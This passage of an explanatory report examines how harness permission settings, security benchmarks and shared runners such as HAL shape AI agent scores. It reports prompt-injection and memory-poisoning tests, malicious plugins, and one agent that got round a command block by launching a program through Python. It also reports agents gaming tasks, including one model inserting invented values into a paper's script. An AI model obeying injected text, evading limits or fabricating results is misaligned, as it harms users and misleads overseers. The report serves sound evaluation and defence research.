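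The first two systems use the same model, and it attempted the same harmful installations in both. Both systems solved 52 of the 60 tasks that needed no package. The open system also solved 28 of the other 40, while the gated system could solve none of them, so the whole difference in success comes from the permission setting. A reader who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the gated system has a weaker but more cautious model.

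The gated system's scores are accurate for a company that runs it overnight with nobody on duty. If staff answer its requests, its success rate will be much higher and its protection much weaker than in the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's own caution should count attempts, which don't depend on who answers the requests.

### When a finding is a defect and when it is a design choice

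Researchers can also disagree about whether an agent's behaviour counts as a security problem. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and accepts plugins and skills from other developers. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scanned it with their own analysis tool, which reported 680 possible security problems. Automatic sorting then classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned the wide powers of OpenClaw's plugins, which the platform trusts by design. The team confirmed 31 of the remaining 65 and marked the other 34 for manual review.

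The same scan can therefore give a count of 680, 65 or 31, depending on the trust model and the standard of proof, and this affects comparisons between products. With an earlier version of the tool, the team found 617 problems in six other agent projects, an average of 103 each. OpenClaw looks worse than all six combined if its raw count of 680 is used, but better than the average project after its results are sorted. A fair comparison would need the same version of the tool and the same sorting rules for all seven.

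OpenClaw's documentation also excludes findings such as prompt injection that does not get past a security boundary. Such exclusions can be reasonable. A plugin is a program the owner chose to install, and installed programs can often read their owner's files, so a report that a plugin can read them does not identify a bug in OpenClaw.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that plugins should not be trusted with all of an agent's powers, because this violates the principle of least privilege. They compare plugins to the extensions of a conventional computer system, for which engineers have developed protections such as code signing and separate privileges. In their tests, malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without added defences, whichever model the agent used. They also cite the discovery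 of more than 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace, which makes it risky to trust an extension just because it is listed there.

The two sides are answering different questions. If OpenClaw's plugins have only the powers its documentation describes, the findings about those powers do not show that its code is broken. But those findings are relevant to a company deciding whether employees may install plugins, because it needs to know how much damage a bad one could do. Some of the 615 may be real defects even under OpenClaw's own rules, since a program did the sorting.

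### Influencing a model, redirecting an agent and causing an effect

A security score also depends on how far an attack must get before the evaluator counts it. Baek and colleagues want to keep three outcomes separate: *model compromise* (a changed reply), *agent compromise* (a changed goal, stored state, plan or action) and *system impact* (a verifiable change, such as a deleted file or a message to an outsider).

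In the invented safety test, suppose the model's reply accepted the planted instruction in 30 of the 50 tasks, and the agent then tried to install the package in 20 of those. An evaluator could count an attack as successful when the reply accepts the instruction, when the agent attempts the installation, or when the installation completes. These definitions give attack success rates of 60%, 40% and 0% for the gated system with nobody answering, and 60%, 40% and 40% for the open system. The permission setting affects only the completion rate. If one paper reports 60% for the gated system and another reports 40% for the open one, the gated system looks more dangerous, although attacks had an effect only on the open one.

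Published studies define a successful attack differently. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and banking, checks whether the attacker's task was completed in a simulated environment. In another study that Baek and colleagues examined, an attack succeeded if it altered an agent's answers to multiple-choice questions. Altered answers are evidence that an attacker can influence the agents, but not that the attacker could make them transfer money.

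### Turning one setting on or off

HarnessSecurity-Bench measures what agents do rather than what their models write. Zhu, Huang and their team placed misleading material in the files and services of 23 coding tasks, without changing the user's legitimate request. Programs checked separately whether the agent had done the work and whether it had taken any unauthorised action. The team tested six harnesses with one model, GLM-5.2, in 2,500 total runs, and compared results with each setting on and off where the harness allowed it.

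The table shows the share of checks passed with each setting off and then on. A lower attack figure is better.

| Setting | Work checks, off → on | Attack checks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 77.1% → 95.4% | 29.2% → 95.6% |
| Network blocked or restricted | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
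| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Limits on external tools | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |

Each row uses its own set of two to four tasks, so the table cannot show which setting is best overall. With so few tasks, a different set could also change the sizes of the effects.

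Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a safeguard. It skips review entirely, unlike Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks actions. When automatic approval was off, the team had a separate model answer the approval requests. Gemini CLI then passed 94.6% of the work checks and only 3.3% of the attack checks. Codex passed about the same share of the work checks but 81.7% of the attack checks. Qwen Code passed no attack checks but only half of the work checks. The approving model and its criteria were the same throughout, so these differences must come largely from the harnesses, for example from which actions each one submits for approval.

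Blocking the network lowered the work score because some legitimate tasks needed it. Of the 162 work checks lost, 161 required a network connection. Results on local code checks barely changed, but the agents could not download what they needed, much like laboratory C's agent when its harness blocked the holiday list.

Averages across harnesses can hide very different outcomes. When the team marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so it did no work and its attack rate was zero. The four other harnesses in that comparison kept their perfect work scores, and their attack rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. Limits on file locations cut the attack rate from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. A paper that reports only that file restrictions were on therefore gives little idea of how well they worked.

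Every harness ran on GLM-5.2, so these results do not cover Claude Code with a Claude model or Codex with a GPT model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the outside services, and a different approving model might have decided differently.

### Influence that persists between sessions

An agent can read hostile text, save it as a note, and act on it days later when the user makes an ordinary request. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven harnesses, using 328 cases that involve seven routes by which content can persist or spread, including memory, skills, tools and session summaries. It ran each case once, under the most permissive unattended setting that each harness supports, so the results mainly show how the model and the rest of the harness behave when permission rules offer little protection.

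HarnessSafe scores each run by how far the attack progresses. A run scores 100 if the agent never encounters the hostile content, 80 if the agent only encounters it, 60 if the content influences the agent, 40 if that influence reaches the later task, and 20 if the agent attempts an unsafe action. A confirmed violation scores 10, or 0 if the evidence also covers the whole chain from entry to effect. The system's score is a weighted average that keeps each route's share of the benchmark.

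GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 in Codex, with confirmed violations in 4.0% of runs, and 39.4 in Claude Code, with confirmed violations in 16.9%. Changing the model mattered at least as much. Six models in Claude Code scored from 22.7 to 58.7, and their violation rates ranged from 54.3% down to 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety claim should apply to a particular pairing of model and harness. Their 328 cases are variants of only 79 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

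Zhang and colleagues argue that attack success rates alone don't show where an attack stopped, but their average score also loses information. A score of 40 could mean that every attack reached the later task and none caused a violation, or that 40% never reached the agent and the other 60% succeeded completely. The average score and the attack success rate can also rank systems differently. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored better than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.3 to 58.7, but had about three times as many violations.

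Another experiment used Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 279 of the cases. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of full runs and in 1.8% when the team cleaned the stored content before the later request. Starting every session with an empty memory would give similar protection, but the agent would lose the notes and skills that make it more useful over time.

### Remedies and their cost in usefulness

Least privilege interferes little with legitimate work when an attack needs different permissions. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, forbidding listed commands, limiting external tools and limiting file locations lowered attack rates by 28 to 48 percentage points with no overall loss of work. Forbidding commands raised the work score, partly because it kept secret keys out of reports the agents had to deliver. An agent can still get around a command list. In one run, the harness refused to start a program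 directly, but the agent started it through the Python interpreter, which was permitted.

Limits are harder for an agent to avoid when something outside its own account enforces them, such as the operating system or a separate machine. An agent that can edit its permissions file can remove its limits. Claude Code guards against one version of this by ignoring a project's settings file if the file would turn on auto mode or skip permission checks. Even an external limit can separate useful downloads from harmful ones only if someone specifies which sites the agent may visit and updates the list as the work changes.

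Some apparent security gains come from removing features. Niu and colleagues tested SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences, on 406 hostile tasks. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 70% in OpenClaw to 22% in SeClaw, partly because SeClaw cannot load plugins that come with skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already close to 22% on every platform, so SeClaw's defences made almost no difference.

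Checks that rarely interfere with a single action can still interrupt many long tasks. Nian and colleagues built a program that inspects each tool call before the harness carries it out. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰) of at least one wrongful stop. The agent may find another way to continue, so fewer than 70% of such tasks may fail, but the program could still hinder far more than 1.2% of them.

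Publishing permission settings takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues ask developers to state, for each version, which mechanisms exist, which are on by default and what they cover. They also want harnesses to display the settings in force, which would help because the requested settings may not take effect. For example, Claude Code starts in Manual mode if a user requests auto mode when it is unavailable.

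Publishing the settings does not show how they affected the result, so evaluators also need to report task success, side effects and approvals together. Bin and colleagues treat control of side effects as one of seven abilities that a command-line agent needs. For the gated system, a joint report would include the 52 repair tasks solved, the number of approval requests, the fact that nobody answered them, and the 20 attempts at a harmful installation, none of which was completed. A company planning to have staff answer the requests would then know not to rely on either the number of tasks solved or the absence of completed installations.

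## What do shared evaluation tools and published logs fix?

Evaluators need a full record of every run to report task success, side effects and approvals together. Other researchers can compare those records only if everyone collected them the same way. Shared evaluation runners are meant to help evaluators keep full records and collect them consistently. One of the best documented is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton project whose team ran into the silently replaced models and broken interfaces described earlier.

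### How HAL runs an agent

HAL is an evaluation runner, although its developers call it a harness. It accepts any agent whose own harness provides a single Python function, `run`, which receives the tasks and returns a dictionary that maps each task's identifier to the agent's answer. The agent's harness can use any prompts, tools or loop to produce the answers. For the working-days task, the input would be the user's report and the old code, and the answer would be the repaired code.

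For each task, HAL starts a fresh container or virtual machine (a simulated computer rented from a cloud company), copies in the agent's code and the task's files, and enforces any time limit. It then copies out the answer and the logs and deletes the machine. The benchmark's software runs in a separate environment because benchmarks often need old library versions that would conflict with the agent's. HAL can use hundreds of machines at once. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut evaluations from weeks to hours. But HAL cannot reliably measure an agent's speed, because busy servers and rate limits slow some runs more than others.

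A monitoring library called Weave records every call to a model, along with its settings, token count and task. HAL multiplies the token counts by current prices to get the cost of each run.

If laboratories A and B had both used HAL for the working-days task, they would have had the same tests and time limit. B's log would also have shown the model requesting permission to install a package and not receiving it. But HAL would not have corrected B's approval setting, because permission settings are part of the agent's harness.

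### The 2025 study

Comparisons of models in the same harness were rare before HAL. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Only two of those benchmarks already had published results for four or more of the nine models in the same harness. The team's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The models included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the scores describe the systems of 2025.

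In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues report the best-known finding, that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their detailed results are weaker. They tested four models at a lower and a higher effort setting, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower in 21 of the 36, and at least three of those 21 were ties. Accuracy therefore fell in at most half of the comparisons, which is about what chance would produce if extra reasoning made no difference.

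Higher effort raised some individual scores and lowered others. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research from its code, it raised o4-mini's score from 15.6% to 35.6% in one harness and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 24.4% in another. These changes amount to nine and five of the benchmark's 45 tasks, and the team ran each system once. The results give evaluators good reason to check whether higher effort is worth paying for, though the study does not show that reasoning is harmful.

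Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose harness and compared it with harnesses designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that general-purpose harnesses sacrifice accuracy. Their appendix reports a partial exception on GAIA, where the general-purpose harness did better in 6 of 9 comparisons, though they had not finished testing every model in both harnesses.

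### Accuracy and cost

HAL plots each system's accuracy against the cost of running it on the whole benchmark. A system is on the *Pareto frontier* if no cheaper system, or mixture of systems, is as accurate. The table gives five results from HAL's page for *ScienceAgentBench*, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks drawn from published research.

| Model and reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Cost | On the frontier |
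|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.75% | $0.19 | yes |
| o4-mini, low | 27.45% | $3.95 | yes |
| o4-mini, high | 27.45% | $11.18 | no |
| o3, medium | 33.33% | $11.69 | yes |
| GPT-5, medium | 30.39% | $18.26 | no |

Kapoor and colleagues use o4-mini and GPT-5 as their example. GPT-5 cost almost five times as much and scored 3 points higher, which means it solved three more tasks at an extra $4.77 each. (The conference version of the paper lists both models at 30%, apparently by mistake.) Each model had only one run, so even that small advantage could be due to chance.

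The comparison with o3 is worse for GPT-5, because o3 solved more tasks for less money. A user who sent each task to o4-mini or o3 with equal probability would expect to spend $7.82 and score 30.39%, which is halfway between their scores and the same as GPT-5's.

The pattern was common in the study, where the most expensive system was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, but a very cheap system can be on the frontier without being much use, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 12.75% here. Harnesses also affect cost. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues list two systems with 9.2% accuracy. One cost $1.74, and the other, which used a different model and harness, cost $111.11.

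These dollar figures become outdated quickly. The price of o3 fell by 80% between its release and the study. HAL also overstates the cost of harnesses that reuse text a provider has stored from an earlier call, because it counts that text at full price and providers usually discount it. Token counts don't depend on prices, and they can lead to different results. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team counted tokens, but for only one when it counted dollars.

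### What the logs revealed

The team could not read 21,730 trajectories, so it used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches trajectories for behaviour that researchers describe in writing. GPT-5 searched 2,184 trajectories from four benchmarks.

Some agents had taken shortcuts. On CORE-Bench Hard, o4-mini was supposed to produce a figure and report an axis label, but it searched the source code for the label instead of running the program. After several errors, DeepSeek V3 edited a paper's script to insert invented values.

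In the eight AssistantBench cases mentioned earlier, other agents came across the benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues describe this in their abstract as searching for the benchmark "instead of solving a task". That goes further than their evidence, because in two of the three examples they published, the agent saw the answer and carried on without using it. A score alone could not show whether an agent had seen the answer or used it.

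The logs also contained mistakes that would be expensive outside a test. On τ-bench's airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. A grader that records only success or failure gives these runs a zero, the same score as an agent that made no booking, even though an airline would much prefer no booking to these mistakes.

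Those mistakes came from runs in τ-bench's few-shot harness. The team had spent about $1,000 on these runs before Docent's results led it to discover that the file of worked examples, which came from the benchmark's official repository, included tasks from the test itself. The team discarded every score from that harness. The wrong charges and refunds still happened, but nobody can say how often the agents would have succeeded without the leak. The team caught the leak by reading logs after the runs, but a short program could have compared the examples with the test tasks beforehand.

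Another fault came from combining a benchmark and a harness written by different people. AssistantBench tells agents to leave the answer blank if they cannot find the information, but the browsing harness told them to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness and explained why they could not answer, and the grader marked these explanations wrong. A shared runner makes such combinations easy to create, so its users have to check that the benchmark's instructions agree with the harness's.

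### How reliable is AI-assisted log reading?

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the flagged trajectories by hand. The table shows *precision*, the share of flags that a person confirmed.

| Benchmark | Behaviour flagged | Precision | Trajectories checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | breaking an instruction | 0.87 | 49 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | checking its own work | 1.00 | 31 |
| τ-bench | breaking an instruction | 0.94 | 36 |

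These are good results, but they cover only three of the descriptions the team gave Docent. None of the three concerned cheating, so the precision of the cheating flags is unknown. The team also did not measure how many cases Docent missed, because that requires people to read long trajectories it had not flagged. A modest random sample would still help. If people read 100 unflagged trajectories and found no cheating, the true rate of cheating among all unflagged trajectories would probably be below 3%.

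GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, so it may have judged its own runs leniently. As a partial check, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 apply one of the AssistantBench descriptions. The two models' agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but two models can make the same errors.

Even correct flags do not show why an agent failed. On AssistantBench, agents broke an instruction in 67% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones. Agents that checked their own work succeeded more often, even after the team adjusted for differences between models and tasks, but this may be because an agent that is doing well has more to check.

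### When a shared harness favours some models

HAL's comparisons depended on the assumption that one harness could work reasonably well for every model. In December 2025 the team reported strong evidence against this assumption in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, had tested Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code. The table compares his results, which the team verified, with those from CORE-Agent, HAL's standard harness for the benchmark.

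| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 ranked first of the four models in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. It solved only four fewer tasks in Claude Code, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks there. Opus 4.5 also cost less to run in Claude Code, at $87 instead of $169 according to HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. A reader of the original leaderboard would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than the older Opus 4.1.

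The team does not know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. In either case, using the same harness made the comparison consistent but not fair to every model.

The runner can also introduce similar biases. HAL called OpenAI's models through an older interface, although OpenAI's newer one handles structured output better for some tasks. This may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models, and repeating the runs in HAL would not have revealed the effect.

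### One error in every score

Carlini also found errors in the benchmark's grader. CORE-Bench had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. If the three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected a correct answer that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation, and one task required a dataset that was no longer online.

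The team removed that task and manually marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers correct, which raised its score from 78% to 95%. No one had noticed the faults when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

The same grader scored every system tested on CORE-Bench Hard, so other scores may also be too low. HAL's leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5. That score, 95%, is not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 62%, which came from the automatic grader alone. Shared tools do make grading errors easier to correct. Because HAL saved every system's answers, the team could regrade them all without paying for new runs.

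### What other tools hold fixed

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, provides standard parts for building evaluations, including tasks, scoring, isolated environments and a trajectory viewer. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues rated it as having limited log analysis and no cost comparison, though they were comparing it with their own product. Inspect and HAL both treat the agent as a whole, so an evaluator can learn that one system did better than another but not which part of the harness was responsible.

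*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) addresses that question with TRACE, a tool built on a single fixed release of Pi, a small open-source harness. A researcher describes a baseline configuration and a set of variations, each of which changes something specific, such as the system prompt, the tools or the agent's memory of the user. Tools can return results prepared in advance, so that every model gets the same search results. TRACE ignores any instructions or skills already on the researcher's computer, which could otherwise affect the experiment unnoticed. It logs the full text sent to the model at every step, along with the model name requested and the one the provider reports.

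Hagar used TRACE to study how a remembered fact about the user changes the sources an agent cites. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question had its own set of ten articles, which was the same for every model and memory. Hagar tested nine memories and a control with none. Each combination was repeated ten times, for 3,000 runs in total. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

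Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing a misleading article by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Because only the memory changed, Hagar can attribute these differences to it with some confidence. But the results apply to models in Pi, and commercial products such as ChatGPT may handle memories differently.

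| Tool | What stays the same | What the evaluator varies | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | tasks, graders, logging and cost calculation | model, harness and benchmark | Which systems solve the most tasks for the money? |
| Inspect | format of tasks, scoring and logs | nearly everything else | How does a system perform on a new test? |
| TRACE | one release of one harness and, if wanted, all tool results | one part of the configuration at a time | Which part changed the agent's behaviour? |

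A leaderboard can also report differences in setup without removing them. One that Snorkel AI hosts for coding agents lists the harness, its version, the reasoning effort and the cost. By the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 16.33% of 196 checkpoints at extra-high effort and 14.80% at medium effort. The extra-high-effort run solved three more checkpoints but cost almost three times as much, at $3.87 per checkpoint instead of $1.33. The two entries also used different versions of Codex, so effort may not be the only reason for the difference. The default view shows only the best-scoring version of each combination, which favours combinations tested in many versions.

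### Publishing logs without publishing answers

HAL's published logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which outsiders can use to check the team's work and reanalyse its data. The logs also contain the tasks and many correct answers, so posting them as ordinary web pages would risk contamination, and agents could find them during a test.

The team therefore encrypts the logs and posts the decryption script and instructions beside the download. This should stop programs that copy web pages indiscriminately, but it will not stop a person who wants the answers. An agent that can browse the web and run commands could also follow the instructions, and anyone who decrypts the logs could repost them unencrypted.

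A team could restrict the logs further by sharing them only with approved researchers or by waiting until the benchmark is retired, but errors such as those in CORE-Bench's grader might then take longer to find. Publishing logs is riskier for private tests. CORE-Bench's developers have not disclosed which papers are in their second set, and a full log from that set would reveal them.

### Who pays for a shared leaderboard?

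Most of HAL's results come from single runs because the team could not afford more. Repeating the whole study five times would have cost about $200,000. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because that evaluation alone would have cost an estimated $20,000. Shared tools also need maintenance, and a bug in Weave took months to resolve even though the team was in direct contact with its engineers.

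Charitable funders and Princeton programmes support HAL, and OpenAI and Google have donated credits for their models. The published logs make it harder to favour a donor unnoticed. Still, a project that relies on donated credits can more easily afford to test the donors' models than their competitors'.

In October 2025 Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for two years and keep adding new models. The website now shows a total of 26,597 runs, but according to an undated notice, the team has paused adding models to concentrate on reliability. The newest models on the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard date from November 2025, so HAL cannot help someone choose between the leading systems of late 2026. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues reflects this change in priorities, covering two benchmarks instead of nine but running every task five times.

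HAL's code is public, so another group could resume the work if it found the money. Until then, readers who use the old scores should note when they looked them up. The conference paper shows Claude Opus 4.1 solving 54% of the SWE-bench sample with the SWE-agent harness, but the website now lists 68% for the same model and harness.

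## Why can two agents' scores not simply be compared?

HAL has no scores for the leading models of late 2026, but ARC-AGI-3 does. This benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the benchmark's standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, 10.9 percentage points more than Astra.

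The order is different on the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, which lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.7%. The page does not label the harnesses, but Astra's figure matches its score in the adapted harness. Fable's figure is far above 81.2%, so it presumably comes from a harness adapted to Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic could each cite accurate figures that put their own model ahead.

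### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who played the same games. An agent that forgets what it has learned wastes actions rediscovering it, so the way a harness handles memory affects the score.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use both settings because ChatGPT and Codex do.

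ARC Prize replied that official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness tuned by one company could give its model an advantage, but a plain harness can also favour models that happen to work well with it. People playing the games remember their own earlier reasoning, which supports OpenAI's approach when models are compared with humans.

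In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores from both harnesses and said the leaderboard would do the same from then on. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cost of each test rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
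|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapted one. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these harnesses would therefore reach very different conclusions about how much effort matters for this model.

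The standard score measures how well a model plays in the same plain interface as every other model, where it must decide what to write down. ARC Prize considers it fair to expect this of a future general intelligence, and the score is also relevant to a developer planning a similarly plain harness. The adapted score measures how well the model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. This is closer to what a Codex customer gets, though Codex also lets the model write and run programs.

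An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness that runs it. GPT-6 Astra needed two memory features to reach 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored only 38.3% with the same features in OpenAI's July test. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. On ARC Prize's results page, OpenAI's best score rises from 7.8% in July, with the standard harness, to 99.95% in September, with the adapted one. With the standard harness for both, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

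### Separating the model from the harness

The November scores for Astra and Fable show how a harness can reverse a ranking.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 89.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| Average | 75.8 | 98.9 | 87.3 |

Fable's average is about 2.2 points above the overall average of 87.3, and Astra's is 2.2 points below it. Scores in the adapted harnesses average 11.6 points above the overall average. If these were the only effects, Astra would score 96.7 (87.3 − 2.2 + 11.6) in its adapted harness. It scored 100. Statisticians call the extra 3.3 points an *interaction*, meaning here that the adapted harness helped Astra more than it helped Fable.

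The order of the two models depends on the harness, because the 3.3-point interaction between model and harness is larger than the 2.2-point difference attributable to the model. An effect that raises both models' scores equally, even one as large as 11.6 points, cannot change their order.

Four scores are too few to show how common such reversals are. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the same idea to 29,923 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The sources in HAL are the models, tasks, harnesses and the interactions between them, just as those in an exam might be the students, questions and examiners.

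Each attempt either passes or fails, so Hardy and colleagues model the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of passing. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. They treat the log-odds of each attempt as the sum of a baseline, separate effects for the task, the model and the harness, and an effect for each pair of these three.

The reliability of a ranking of models is then

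R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T n_H)).

- σ²_M is the variance between models in the part of their performance that persists across tasks and harnesses. This is the signal.
- σ²_MT is the variance of the model-task interaction, which arises because some models suit some tasks.
- σ²_MH is the variance of the model-harness interaction, which arises because some models suit some harnesses.
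- σ²_e is the remaining variance, which combines chance with any effect peculiar to one model, task and harness together. HAL rarely repeated the same combination, so its data cannot separate these two. The model of pass/fail outcomes sets this term to π²/3, or about 3.29.
- n_T is the number of tasks, and n_H is the number of harnesses in which every model attempts them.

R ranges from 0, when the scores contain no information about which model is better, to 1, when they order the models perfectly. It describes the reliability of a ranking, whereas Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently one agent behaves. The formula omits the task and harness effects because a hard task or a poor harness that affects every model equally does not change the models' order.

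To see how different ways of allocating a budget affect the result, suppose that σ²_M, σ²_MT and σ²_MH are all 1. These values are invented for illustration.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.020 + 0.500 + 0.033) | 0.64 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | 1 / (1 + 0 + 0.500 + 0) | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 1 / (1 + 0.020 + 0.167 + 0.011) | 0.83 |
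| 17 | 6 | 102 | 1 / (1 + 0.059 + 0.167 + 0.032) | 0.80 |

With two harnesses, adding tasks cannot raise reliability above 0.67, because every new task repeats the same two sets of model-harness interactions. Adding four more harnesses raises reliability to 0.83. For about the same number of runs, 17 tasks in six harnesses give a much more reliable ranking than 50 tasks in two.

If the effects and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the scores put two randomly chosen models in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, where R is the reliability. This gives about 80% for a reliability of 0.64 and 87% for 0.83, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

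A buyer comparing complete systems needs a different formula. If Astra does especially well in Codex, that advantage is noise when ranking models, but it benefits a Codex customer. For systems, Hardy and colleagues count the variances of models, harnesses and the model-harness interaction as signal, and only variation between tasks and the remaining variance as noise. If the harness and harness-task variances are also 1, the reliability of ranking systems on 50 tasks is 3/(3 + 5.29/50), or 0.97. Running the same 50 tasks in two harnesses would rank the models with a reliability of only 0.64.

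### What the HAL data show

The real data show the same contrast. Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. By the conversion above, the rankings would put two randomly chosen systems in the right order 92% to 98% of the time, and two models 63% to 87%. These averages include many easy comparisons between strong and weak models. When Hardy and colleagues combined the benchmarks, the order of many neighbouring models was still close to chance.

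They also estimated how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Even when overall agreement is high, a particular model's rank can still change a lot. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first of four models with one harness and last with another.

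A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. If that is right, two harnesses with the same average score could still suit different work.

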